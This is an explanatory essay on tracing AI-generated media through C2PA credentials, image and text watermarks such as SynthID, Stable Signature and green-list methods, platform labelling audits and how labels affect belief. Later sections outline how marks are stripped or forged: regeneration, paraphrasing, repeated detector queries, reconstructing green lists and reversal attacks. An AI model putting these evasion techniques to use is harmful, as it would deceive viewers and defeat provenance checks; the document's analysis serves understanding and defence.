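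Many generators let users upload an image as a guide to style. The white paper recommends listing this image as an ingredient, and one of its examples is a watercolour titled "Style Reference". If the image has a manifest, the new file should include that too. This is the closest the current standard comes to crediting the source of a style. For example, if an illustrator's drawings carry signed credentials with her name, a picture made by uploading one of them could be traced to her.

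A picture's provenance record can identify the model's training data in two ways. The white paper says that the picture's manifest may refer directly to the dataset. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes an indirect way, in which the manifest lists the model, and the model's own credential lists the training data among its ingredients. The dataset's credential can contain the address and hash of each file.

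This would work well for small retrained models. According to the guidance, such a model's credential should list both the original model and the extra training data. If 5you had followed the guidance in 2022, his model's credential would have listed Stable Diffusion and a set of Kim Jung Gi's drawings. A viewer could then have traced any picture whose credential listed the model back to that dataset, although somebody would still have had to write Kim's name in the dataset's description.

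For a large general model, every picture would point to the same list of training files, much as the EU's training-data summary covers all of a model's output. An illustrator could hash her own files and search for the hashes, but she would find a match only if the developer had used exactly the same files, since even a resized copy of a drawing has a different hash. The specification also permits a developer to leave files out of the list, and to describe a private model in a few words without giving access to it. Even a complete list wouldn't show which files influenced the station.

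| Information | Status in the standard |
| --- | --- |
| AI source code | Required for newly generated files |
| Name of the software that made the manifest | Required |
| Type of model | Required only if the tool adds an AI disclosure |
| Name of the model | Optional |
| Prompt | Optional |
| Reference image | Recommended, not required |
| Training data | Optional |
| Artist whose style the user requested | No dedicated field |

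C2PA (2025) notes that its specifications don't define how companies implement them in practice, so the existence of a field is no evidence that a generator uses it. OpenAI, for example, leaves out the prompt. The surest way to find out what a generator records is to open a new file from it in a credential reader, and to repeat the test after updates.

Information about sources is also easier to remove later. A program may delete assertions from an earlier manifest, for example to protect personal data or trade secrets, if the new manifest declares the deletion. It must not delete the list of actions, which contains the code marking AI as the source, and a verifier will report a failure if the list is missing. A later program can therefore remove the prompt within the rules while leaving the AI mark in place.

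### Which tools and cameras issue credentials

The standard has wide nominal support. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) reports more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates. Membership doesn't oblige a company to sign anything, and a company may add credentials in one product but not another.

OpenAI's image generators, Adobe's Firefly and Google's Gemini attach credentials to the images they generate. Adobe's Photoshop can also add an editing history. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first camera with the technology built in. Sony, Nikon and Canon have since offered it on some models, and Google added it to its Pixel 10 phones in 2025.

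A camera's manifest typically includes details of the device, a thumbnail and a hash of the photograph. Photographers can use it to show that a picture began in a camera. A signed photograph of a drawing doesn't show who drew it, so illustrators would do better with a drawing program that signs its exports, ideally with the identity extension. They could also use the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* to state whether developers may train AI on the file.

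### Recovering a lost manifest

A manifest is only data stored with a picture, so anyone can delete it, and a screenshot of the picture won't include it. The standard therefore allows a second link between the manifest and the picture, called a soft binding, which can be a watermark or a fingerprint. Both are meant to survive changes that would break an ordinary hash, such as saving the picture at a lower resolution.

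For a lost manifest to be recoverable, the generator must store a copy in an online repository before it releases the file. It must also embed a watermark that contains an identifier, or calculate a fingerprint of the file. When a fact-checker later finds a copy of the flooded station file without its manifest, her software reads the watermark or calculates the fingerprint again. C2PA publishes a list of recognised methods, and an entry may include the address of a service that can look up the result. The service returns the stored manifest, and the software must confirm that the watermark or fingerprint recorded in the manifest matches the one it searched for.

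The ordinary hash in a recovered manifest usually won't match the copy, because somebody has since resized or re-encoded the picture, and the specification allows for this. The fact-checker learns which original the copy probably came from, but she can't conclude that the copy is unaltered. She should be even more careful with a fingerprint, because two similar pictures can share one.

The specification has separate actions for adding a "bound" watermark, which can lead back to a manifest, and an "unbound" one, which has no link to a manifest. Even a bound watermark can't help recover a manifest if nobody stored it or the repository has closed. A recovered manifest contains only what the original did, so if the generator left out the prompt, the illustrator's name will still be missing.

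## How watermarks in images and text work

A watermark is a signal in the content itself, so it may survive a screenshot that loses the manifest. Text can also carry a watermark, in the choice of words. This is useful because people usually copy text without any file that could hold metadata.

Engineers were already hiding signals in digital images in the 1990s, mostly by changing pixels or frequencies according to fixed rules. Stable Diffusion originally came with a watermark of this kind. Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested one such method in *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023), using a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked images. The detector found 62% of the marked images, but only 9% on average when the test included edits such as cropping and blurring. Newer methods add the mark to the finished image with a neural network, build it into the generator, or start the generation from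 specially prepared noise.

### Hiding bits in a finished picture

Google's SynthID marks a picture after the generator has made it. One neural network, the encoder, takes the picture and a string of bits (ones and zeros) and makes tiny changes across the pixels. A second network, the decoder, later estimates the bits without seeing the original. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how developers train such a pair:

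- The encoder hides a random string of bits in a training image.
- A program alters the marked image, for example by cropping, compressing or brightening it.
- The decoder estimates the bits from the altered copy.
- The program adjusts both networks so that the decoder makes fewer mistakes.

The encoder could make this easy by covering the picture with a loud pattern. To prevent that, the developers set a limit:

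difference(original, marked) ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest visible change allowed. A larger ε leaves room for more bits or a more robust signal, but people are more likely to notice the watermark.

Google chose this design so that one detector could cover every image generator it runs, including future ones. The design also suits generators that don't work by removing noise, such as the image tool added to ChatGPT in 2025. The drawback is that the encoder always alters the picture slightly.

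The published tests used SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, which embeds 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. The researchers applied 30 kinds of edit to 10,000 photographs and allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The detector found 99.98% of watermarked images when the edits' strength varied at random, and 99.72% at the harshest settings. Meta's WAM, the best of the other systems compared, found 90.62% and 83.37%.

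Reading the whole message is harder than detecting that a picture is marked. On average, the decoder read 99.59% of bits correctly after random edits. If the errors were independent and equally common in every picture, all 136 bits would be correct only about 57% of the time. A deployed system therefore needs some redundancy, such as storing the same information twice. SynthID also has a separate output for whether a mark is present, so software can recognise a damaged picture as marked even if it can't read the message.

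To test how visible the watermarks were, the researchers asked people to look for defects in generated pictures with and without them, and collected 10,000 ratings for each method. SynthID-O added the fewest visible defects. StegaStamp, an older method, resisted noise and compression extremely well but added the most.

These results are impressive, but Google DeepMind was testing its own product, and it measured the detection rates on photographs. Gowal and colleagues list sparse drawings, pixel art and black-and-white images among the difficult cases, because changes are harder to hide in plain areas. They suggest leaving nearly uniform images unmarked. A drawing of a few pen lines in a living illustrator's style may therefore carry no watermark, or a weaker one than a painting of a railway station would.

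### Building the mark into the generator

Users who have the code can easily skip a watermark encoder that runs after the generator. With the original Stable Diffusion, they only had to disable one line. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed putting the watermark into the model's weights instead.

Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture. A network called the latent decoder then expands the result into full-size pixels, and this is the only part that Stable Signature changes. The researchers first trained an encoder and an extractor, much like SynthID's pair, and threw the encoder away. They then chose a fixed signature of 48 bits and adjusted the latent decoder to reduce this error:

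error = signature error + λ × visible difference

The signature error is large if the extractor can't read the chosen bits from the output. The visible difference measures how far the output departs from the original decoder's version, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The adjustment took about a minute on one graphics processor and used fewer than 500 images. Afterwards, every picture from the generator carried the signature without any extra step.

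An unmarked picture should match about 24 of the 48 bits by chance. If the detector requires at least 41 matches, it should wrongly flag fewer than one unmarked picture in a million. With a stricter false-alarm limit of one in a billion, the detector found 99% of unaltered pictures from the marked generator. That fell to 84% when the pictures were cropped to a tenth of their size, and to 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression. The researchers measured the detection rates but calculated the false-alarm rates, because measuring those would have taken too many pictures.

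A company could also give each customer a copy of the generator with a different signature. Fernandez and colleagues estimated that they could identify the right copy among 100,000 for 98% of unaltered pictures and 40% of those with the combined edits. As the number of signatures grows, accidental matches become more likely, so the threshold for matching bits has to be higher.

*METR* (2024), which proposes a different image watermark, points out that Stable Signature needs a separately trained latent decoder for every message. Stable Signature therefore suits a company with a few hundred business customers better than one with millions of users. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, an independent study for the European Commission, Fritz (2026) adds that methods of this type often reduce picture quality and that their watermarks hold up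 poorly when another AI model regenerates the image.

### A pattern in the starting noise

Tree-Ring puts the mark in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad to very fine. The program writes a pattern of concentric rings among the broad waves and converts the result back into noise. The generator then runs as usual, with no later changes to the pixels. The pattern slightly changes the layout of the scene, but viewers can't distinguish this from the effect of a different random start.

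To check a picture, the model's owner runs the process backwards and estimates the noise it came from. This works well enough without the prompt. The detector then calculates how far the recovered pattern is from the secret one:

*d* = (1 / *n*) × Σ |*kᵢ* − *yᵢ*|

The sum runs over the *n* positions that the pattern covers, where *kᵢ* is the secret value at position *i* and *yᵢ* is the value recovered there. A small *d* means the picture probably carries the mark. The rings help the mark survive rotation, because rotating a picture also rotates its Fourier transform, and a ring looks the same after a rotation.

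Wen and colleagues detected the watermark in every unaltered picture at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Across unaltered copies and six kinds of edit, their average detection rate was 69%, against 45% for the best older method they tried. However, the ring pattern can't serve many users. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) cites later work showing that different Tree-Ring keys are hard for detectors to tell apart.

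Later methods also mark the starting noise but use different patterns. Gaussian Shading uses a key to choose the region from which the noise is drawn. Each picture looks normal, but Fritz notes that pictures made with the same key vary less than they should. The PRC watermark avoids this by choosing a new region for every picture, using an error-correcting code that looks random to anyone without the key. It can also carry a message. Neither method would work directly on a generator that doesn't start from noise.

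### Which companies use SynthID

Among these image watermarks, SynthID has the widest known use. Google announced it in August 2023, and by October 2025 it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. A year later the company put the total at over 180 billion pieces of content, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Nobody knows how much AI-made media exists, so the share that carries a mark can't be calculated from this figure.

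Google, OpenAI and Nvidia all use SynthID. Google opened its detector to the public on 7 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the detector covers four companies, so finding no watermark doesn't prove that a person made the file. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that support for Apple's models should follow "soon".

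Google now relies more on its hidden watermark, SynthID, than it used to. In August 2026 it began letting users remove the visible watermark from AI content, as Bonk reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (2026), but SynthID stays in the file.

### Green and red words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A watermark can influence that pick.

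Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the green-list method, the starting point for much of the later work. In its secret version, the program goes through these steps for each token:

- It combines the previous token with a key and uses the result to set a random number generator.
- The random number generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
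- The program adds a small bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
- It picks the next token using the adjusted scores.

The split changes from token to token, so "flooded" might be green after "the" and red after "a". Readers see ordinary sentences. A detector with the key can recreate each split and count the green tokens, without using the language model at all. It then calculates:

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

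*T* is the number of tokens checked, *G* is the number that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text should contain about γ*T* green tokens. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, which measures how much that count varies by chance. So *z* is the number of standard deviations by which *G* exceeds the expected count.

For a text of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary on the green list, the detector expects 100 green tokens. Suppose it finds 130:

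*z* = (130 − 0.5 × 200) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed only about three times in 100,000. This text exceeds the threshold, but with 128 green tokens it would have fallen just short.

In their test, the researchers generated passages of about 200 tokens with a small language model and a bonus of 2. The passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, well over the threshold, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. The researchers also found that repeated word pairs can cause false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name thirty times gains thirty green tokens. To prevent this, they count each repeated pair only once.

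A larger bonus makes detection easier but pushes the model towards words it would otherwise be unlikely to choose. *WaterJudge* (2024) studies this trade-off between quality and detection. Later methods try to avoid this trade-off. *BiMark* (2025), for instance, uses a coin flip to choose the lists so that the model's word probabilities stay the same on average. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adapts the method to models that don't write strictly from left to right.

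### Tournament sampling

Google's watermark for text, SynthID-Text, uses a knockout tournament between possible next words. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The program combines the last four tokens with a secret key to determine several scoring functions. Each function gives every token a score of 0 or 1 that looks random to anyone without the key.

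Suppose the model has written "The station was" and the tournament has two rounds. The program draws four candidates according to the model's own probabilities, and a word can appear more than once:

| Round | Match | Scores | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First function | dark against flooded | 0 and 1 | flooded |
| First function | empty against dark | 1 and 0 | empty |
| Second function | flooded against empty | 0 and 1 | empty |

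The program writes "empty" and starts a new tournament for the next word. If two candidates have the same score, it chooses between them at random. A tournament with *m* rounds has 2 to the power of *m* candidates. The researchers generally used 30 rounds, which would require more than a billion candidates, so software can calculate each word's probability of winning directly instead of running the whole tournament.

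The detector recomputes the scores and averages them over the whole text. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for text produced by these tournaments. Each extra round adds evidence, but less than the round before it.

The tournament need not change how often the model uses a word. In any one tournament the key favours some candidates, but the advantage evens out across many different scoring functions. If the model would have written "empty" 20% of the time, it still does so 20% of the time on average. This holds as long as each match has exactly two candidates. Matches with more candidates make the watermark stronger but distort the model's choices. Google's standard setting also makes repeated answers to the same prompt somewhat less varied.

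Readers don't seem to notice a difference between watermarked and unmarked text. Dathathri and colleagues found no loss of quality in side-by-side human ratings of the two, or in feedback on nearly 20 million live responses from Gemini, Google's chatbot. This is strong evidence that the watermark doesn't spoil everyday answers. But chatbot feedback is an imprecise measure of literary prose, so it could miss a small change in the rhythm of a short story.

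Google later used SynthID-Text in Gemini. OpenAI was preparing an invisible mark for ChatGPT's text in the EU in October 2026, according to ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026).

### Why short or predictable text holds little signal

Every text watermark needs many words to be detected reliably. If 13 of the 20 tokens in a sentence (65%) are green, *z* is only about 1.3. About 13% of unmarked sentences of that length contain at least 13 green tokens, so the result is only weak evidence of a watermark. For a fixed green share, *z* grows with the square root of the length, so a text has to be four times as long to double *z*.

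The watermark also works better when the model has several plausible next words. If green and red tokens are equally likely, a bonus of 2 raises the chance of picking a green one from 50% to 88%. But suppose the model is 99% sure that the next word is "dog", as it might be after "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". If "dog" is red and the remaining 1% belongs to green words, the model still writes "dog" 93% of the time. A tournament also has little effect here, because nearly every candidate is "dog".

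The rules of a programming language often dictate the next symbol, which leaves little room for a watermark in computer code. The EU's exemptions for source code and single words fit the limits of text watermarking well, though those limits may not be why legislators chose them. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), leaves text out of its main analysis partly because detection gets worse on short passages and after paraphrasing.

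Text watermarks are also harder to detect in memorised passages. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that when their detector missed a watermark, the model had typically repeated human writing almost word for word. A model that copies a novelist's sentences may therefore leave a weaker watermark than one that writes new sentences in her style, even though she has a much clearer claim to credit for the copied sentences.

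The problem may get worse as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, and that training on human feedback can narrow the range further.

### False alarms

A detector's threshold matters a great deal when a platform checks every upload. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag a million of every billion unmarked pictures. At a rate of one in a million, it would wrongly flag a thousand. Even the 0.1% rate is lower than that of the best detector Fernandez and colleagues knew of in 2023 that judged images by appearance alone, which caught half of all generated images while wrongly flagging one real image in a hundred.

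A stricter threshold makes the detector wrongly label fewer human-made pictures as AI-generated, but also miss more watermarked pictures that people have cropped or compressed. The company that runs the detector has to decide which mistake is worse. An illustrator whose hand-made drawing gets an "AI" label would probably prefer the stricter threshold.

For SynthID, Google's researchers favour setting the threshold by experiment. They run the detector on *n* images that they know are unmarked, and count how many score at least as high as the picture in question. If that number is *k*, then:

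*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*n* + 1)

A small *p* means that an unmarked picture would rarely score so high. If none of 9,999 unmarked test images scores as high, *p* is 1 in 10,000. Showing that false alarms are as rare as one in a million would take about a million test images, and they would have to resemble what people upload. A false alarm rate measured on holiday photographs would be a poor guide to the rate for manga. The software can also return no answer when the score is unclear.

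### Who can run a detector, and why keys are secret

The public version of the green-list method splits the vocabulary by a publicly known rule. Anyone with the rule and the model's list of tokens can check a text on their own computer. *WaterJudge* suggests that several models with the same vocabulary could share one rule, so that a single detector would work for all of them.

But a forger could use the same rule to replace green words with red ones, or to write a text full of green words and blame it on the model. A secret key makes both harder, though it also means outsiders have to send their text to whoever holds the key and trust the answer.

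If the split depends only on the previous token, an attacker without the secret key can gradually reconstruct the lists by submitting huge numbers of token pairs to the detector. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a complete reconstruction would take about 2.5 billion submitted tokens, or 125 trillion if the split depends on the previous two tokens. Using more previous tokens is safer still, but changing one token then disturbs the lists for several tokens after it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend two or three tokens for the simple version.

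| Method | What a person needs to check for the mark |
| --- | --- |
| SynthID for images | Access to the decoder, usually through a website |
| Stable Signature | The extractor and the signature |
| Tree-Ring | The generator itself and the secret pattern |
| Green list | The token list and the splitting rule, plus the key if there is one |
| SynthID-Text | The scoring method and the key |

An attacker can use a detector to remove a watermark without knowing how the detector works, by changing a picture slightly, checking it, and repeating until the detector no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues therefore recommend extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before a company makes a detector public. Google bars bulk queries on its own detector. Rijo reports that Google also deletes uploads after returning the result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours.

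### What the hidden bits can carry

The simplest watermark only shows that a particular system probably processed the content. A watermark that carries a longer message can also identify the model version, the business customer or even the user. Gowal and colleagues use such messages to distinguish the models and companies that share SynthID. The message can also contain an identifier that links to a stored Content Credential.

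An image watermark can hold a number that identifies an artist. Twenty bits can distinguish more than a million artists, and SynthID-O holds 136 bits. A provider could keep a numbered list of artists and have its encoder record in each picture the number of the artist named in the prompt. Fritz writes that current text watermarks can hold only a few bits, so a novelist's number wouldn't fit.

Unless a provider adds such a number, the message is the same whichever artist the user asks for. SynthID's pixel changes vary from picture to picture to stop people from transplanting the mark, but they depend on the image and the message, and don't identify anyone's influence. Stable Signature builds its mark into the latent decoder. If Stable Diffusion had contained such a mark in 2022, and 5you had left the decoder unchanged when he trained the model on Kim Jung Gi's drawings, his version would have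 put the same 48 bits in a battlefield in Kim's style and a plain photograph of a teapot.

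## Whether marks survive copying and inform viewers

Most people come across AI-made pictures as copies on social media, and platforms often delete the credentials during upload. In 2025 The Washington Post tested several platforms with an AI-made video that carried Content Credentials. None of them kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube gave any notice, and viewers had to open the video's description to find it. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

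Platforms delete metadata for reasons that have little to do with AI. Fritz names file size and privacy. A set of credentials often takes up more than 10 kilobytes and is sometimes larger than the picture it describes. Photographs can also contain the location where they were taken, so a platform that deletes all metadata protects users who forgot the location was there.

The newest test is more encouraging. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 17 photorealistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools. Fifteen of the files contained machine-readable signs of AI. The researchers uploaded them to four platforms and checked for automatic labels a day later:

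| Platform | Uploads labelled | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube (videos only) | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| All four | 36 of 59 | 61% |

All four platforms labelled the files from Google's Gemini. Instagram and X labelled the picture from ChatGPT, but TikTok didn't. The researchers then downloaded what they could and found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals, but not those that OpenAI's and Google's own checkers can read. Both companies use the SynthID watermark, so that was probably the signal that survived. A fact-checker who finds the flooded railway station on TikTok may be able to trace it to an OpenAI tool, even though TikTok's viewers see no label.

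Platforms can also overlook a mark that is still in the file. Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. IPTC concludes that those three don't check the metadata field Meta AI uses.

### Removing a mark on purpose

Nobody in those tests was trying to hide anything. Someone who wants to remove credentials can take a screenshot, and visible watermarks are nearly as easy to erase. Tools for removing the watermark from OpenAI's Sora 2 videos spread across the web in October 2025.

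Hidden image watermarks take more skill to remove. Google's tests of SynthID showed that compression alone does little to the best of them. Regeneration is a more serious threat, because an AI model can redraw a picture so that it looks the same to a viewer but loses the tiny pixel changes that carry the signal. Young and colleagues cite a 2024 competition whose winning entry removed watermarks almost perfectly with minimal damage to the images. They also cite later work in which AI editing broke watermarks designed to withstand ordinary distortions. These results make it hard to believe that any watermark is impossible to remove, but they don't show how often SynthID would fail, because a method that works against one watermark may not work against another.

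Text watermarks are weaker still. According to Young and colleagues, all of them are vulnerable to paraphrasing by a person or a program. For example, a student who rewords an essay to make it sound more natural could weaken the watermark without knowing it was there.

Removing credentials would be riskier if people treated their absence as suspicious. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), a paper on watermarks and AI oversight, points out that genuine content, including scans of drawings made on paper, would then need credentials too.

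### Making a real photograph look fake

The presence of a mark can also mislead viewers. Suppose a bystander photographs a police officer beating a protester, and somebody who wants to discredit the picture uses an AI tool to retouch a patch of pavement. The tool correctly records that AI changed part of the image. If a website reduces that record to the words "AI-generated", many viewers will dismiss the beating as fake. The attacker doesn't have to break a signature or put a false statement in the manifest. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack.

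A rival could use the same trick against an illustrator, making a trivial AI edit to her drawing and then pointing to the label as proof that she doesn't draw her own work. Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools show where the edit occurred and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the change matters.

Forgery can also make an AI picture look real. An attacker with a stolen signing key could pass off a generated image as a camera photograph, and checking software might accept it until somebody reported the theft and the list of trusted signers changed. Copying a hidden watermark from one picture to another is difficult but possible. Anyone can fake a visible mark by pasting the Content Credentials icon onto a picture.

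*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA specifications, argues that some of the standard's advocates have oversold it. The standard doesn't protect every part of a file, and the unprotected parts can include ordinary metadata, such as the date. If a website displayed a false, unsigned date beside the verified credentials, an old photograph of a flood could appear to have been taken this morning.

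### What Microsoft counts as high confidence

Young and colleagues' January 2026 report for Microsoft examined whether credentials, watermarks and fingerprints work better together. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a company generates and signs a file in a secure data centre, applies all three methods and stores records that link them. They then listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after various errors and attacks. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of those followed one of two routes:

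- The file contains a valid manifest, and the hash in the manifest matches the file.
- The file's watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the file.

High confidence here means that the file and the company's statements about it have not changed since they were signed. The statements could still be false. A fingerprint match alone is never enough for high confidence, though it can give an investigator a useful lead.

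A resized or compressed copy of the flooded station picture can't meet the exact-match requirement, even if its watermark is still readable. Young and colleagues suggest that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that companies give forensic investigators access to the weaker ones. A tool that followed this advice strictly would show no result for many of the pictures people check. A platform could avoid some of the problem by checking each uploaded file before compressing it and displaying the result beside the post.

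Young and colleagues expect that sophisticated attackers, such as governments and organised criminals, could still defeat all three methods. They also doubt credentials signed offline on ordinary computers, because a computer's owner can usually alter the signing program or make it sign something false. Phones protect their programs better, and newer C2PA certificates can show how secure the signing device was. Rejecting offline signatures would be a poor solution, because people documenting abuses may have no internet connection. These admissions are more credible because Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in presenting the technology favourably.

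### How many generators and platforms use marks

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking duties applied. They found machine-readable marks in images from 19 (38%), though five of those generators marked only some of their images. Nine (18%) put a visible label on a test picture meant as a deepfake. Five of the nine let users avoid the label, often by paying, and the other four (8%) always applied it.

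Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their images. Among ten open models and apps on the sharing site Hugging Face, only two did, although developers such as Stability AI marked images from the same models on their own websites. Smaller companies that build apps on other people's models often lose the marks.

Labelling by platforms has probably improved since then. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that five platforms had labelled 169 of its 516 AI-made posts, or about a third. In a second audit in March 2026, Indicator found that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of such posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Six months later it labelled 14 of the 17 files in Rijsbosch and colleagues' upload test. Instagram may have improved a lot, but the two audits used different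 tools, and Indicator found that the device used for uploading could also affect the result.

Test uploads may also make the platforms' labelling look better than it is, because the researchers left every mark intact. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also searched the same four platforms for ordinary users' posts on topics such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and annotated a sample of 400 by hand. Only 14 (33%) of the 43 deepfakes they identified had a platform label. The median number of views was 160,000 across all the deepfakes in the study with available figures, including some found through AI-related keywords.

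The sample is small, and the annotators may have missed the most convincing fakes, so the true share of labelled deepfakes could be lower. The study also can't distinguish users who removed a mark from those whose tool never added one. But a viewer interested in the subjects where deception matters most would have seen more unlabelled deepfakes than labelled ones.

Public tools for detecting AI-generated media were often missing or unreliable too. In August 2026, when California's law already required such tools, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 large AI providers and couldn't find one for seven of them. Only one of the detectors they found recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

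### What labels do to belief

Labels that reach viewers make them slightly more sceptical. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-made images, some labelled and some not. Labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

The effect depended on the label's wording. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Labels that mentioned only AI barely changed how likely people said they were to share or like a post. The data come from late 2023, when fewer people had used image generators. Every picture in the experiments was both AI-made and misleading,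 so the results can't show how labels affect people's responses to honest pictures or to unlabelled ones.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) filled that gap in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, with a survey of 1,354 people. They showed participants posts that paired true and false claims with AI-made and human-made images. Labels again reduced belief in false claims paired with AI images. But participants became more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims paired with labelled AI images.

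People in this experiment seem to have read the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true. This easy mistake helps anyone who can keep a label off a misleading picture. An old photograph with a false caption can mislead without any AI, and it gains credibility when the posts around it have warnings. If only a third of the deepfakes on a subject have labels, the rest may well benefit in the same way. The experiment is good evidence that unlabelled content can gain unearned trust, although a survey can't measure how large the effect would be for someone scrolling quickly through a feed.

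Some content still influences people who know how it was made. Clark and Lewandowsky report this effect for videos in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians and fact-checks didn't fully restore it. PsyPost reports an experiment on written political messages in which 92% of participants believed the label naming the author as human or AI, but the label didn't change how persuasive the messages were.

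Whether that last result counts as a failure depends on what the label is for. Nearly everyone learned who or what had written the message, which is all a record of origin is meant to tell them. The European Commission also wants labels to reduce manipulation, and the label had no measurable effect on that. An argument for a policy doesn't become worse because a machine wrote it, so readers may have been right to judge it on its merits. A fabricated video of a politician is different, because its effect depends on viewers believing the event happened.

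### Open-weight models and detection without marks

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can switch off a separate watermarking step. A skilled user can remove even a mark built into the weights by retraining the part that produces it. From 2027, California will bar hosting sites from knowingly offering generators that don't add durable marks. That may change what most people download, but it won't affect copies they already have.

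Detectors that need no mark look for traces that generation leaves in the picture. Young and colleagues estimate that good ones could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. But in difficult tests with leading generators, fewer than 70% of the images that off-the-shelf detectors flagged were AI-made. Deliberate attacks have reduced the share of fakes that some detectors catch to below 30%. Pictures in which AI changed only one area are also harder to detect.

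Even a good detector's flags can be unreliable if AI images are rare. Take a million images, of which 10% are AI-made, and a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

AI-made images flagged = 100,000 × 0.90 = 90,000

other images flagged = 900,000 × 0.01 = 9,000

share of flags that are wrong = 9,000 / (90,000 + 9,000) = 1/11 ≈ 9%

So about one flag in eleven is wrong, although the false-alarm rate is only 1%. The detector also misses 10,000 AI-made images. With the same detector and a different mix of images, the reliability of a flag changes a great deal:

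| AI-made share of the million | AI-made images flagged | Other images flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | About 1% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | About 9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | About 52% |

The bottom row could describe a website for hand-drawn art. If the detector flags an illustrator's picture there, she is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, so the website shouldn't ban her on that evidence alone. YouTube has a sensible rule for its own detection system, introduced in May 2026. Creators can remove a label based only on the system's output, but not one based on more reliable signals.

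Young and colleagues note that as these detectors improve, people trust them more, so the remaining mistakes do more harm. A fake that passes a detector known to be accurate may be more convincing than one that nobody checked.

### Whether imperfect marks are worth having

Defenders of marking can accept most of this and reply that few people who make AI pictures are trying to deceive anyone. The users who turned their family photographs into Studio Ghibli-style images, for example, had no reason to remove a watermark. Someone may also generate a picture of a flooded station as a joke, and a stranger may repost it a week later as news. If the watermark survives, a journalist can trace the picture to an AI tool.

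The upload tests support this reply, since the results for Gemini show that labelling works when a file keeps its marks and a platform checks for them. Rijsbosch and colleagues conclude that labels already provide transparency on a large scale, and on average 9% of the posts they found through risky topics had a label. Adding marks also takes few resources, so they don't have to stop every fraud to be worthwhile.

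The reply is weaker when marking is meant to protect against deliberate deception. A competent fraudster can use an open-weight model, remove the mark or attach a real photograph to a false claim. It is unknown how many fraudsters take these steps, and some are surely careless enough to get caught. But the people whose pictures most need marks also have the strongest motive to avoid them.

The findings support treating a verified mark as good evidence that an AI tool handled a file, and drawing almost no conclusion from a missing one. Platforms could help by stating beside each AI label that the label does not indicate whether a claim is true, and that unlabelled posts may also be AI-made. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' results suggest that many viewers currently think labels do indicate whether a claim is true, and that unlabelled posts are not AI-made.

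## Whether an artist should be credited for an imitated style

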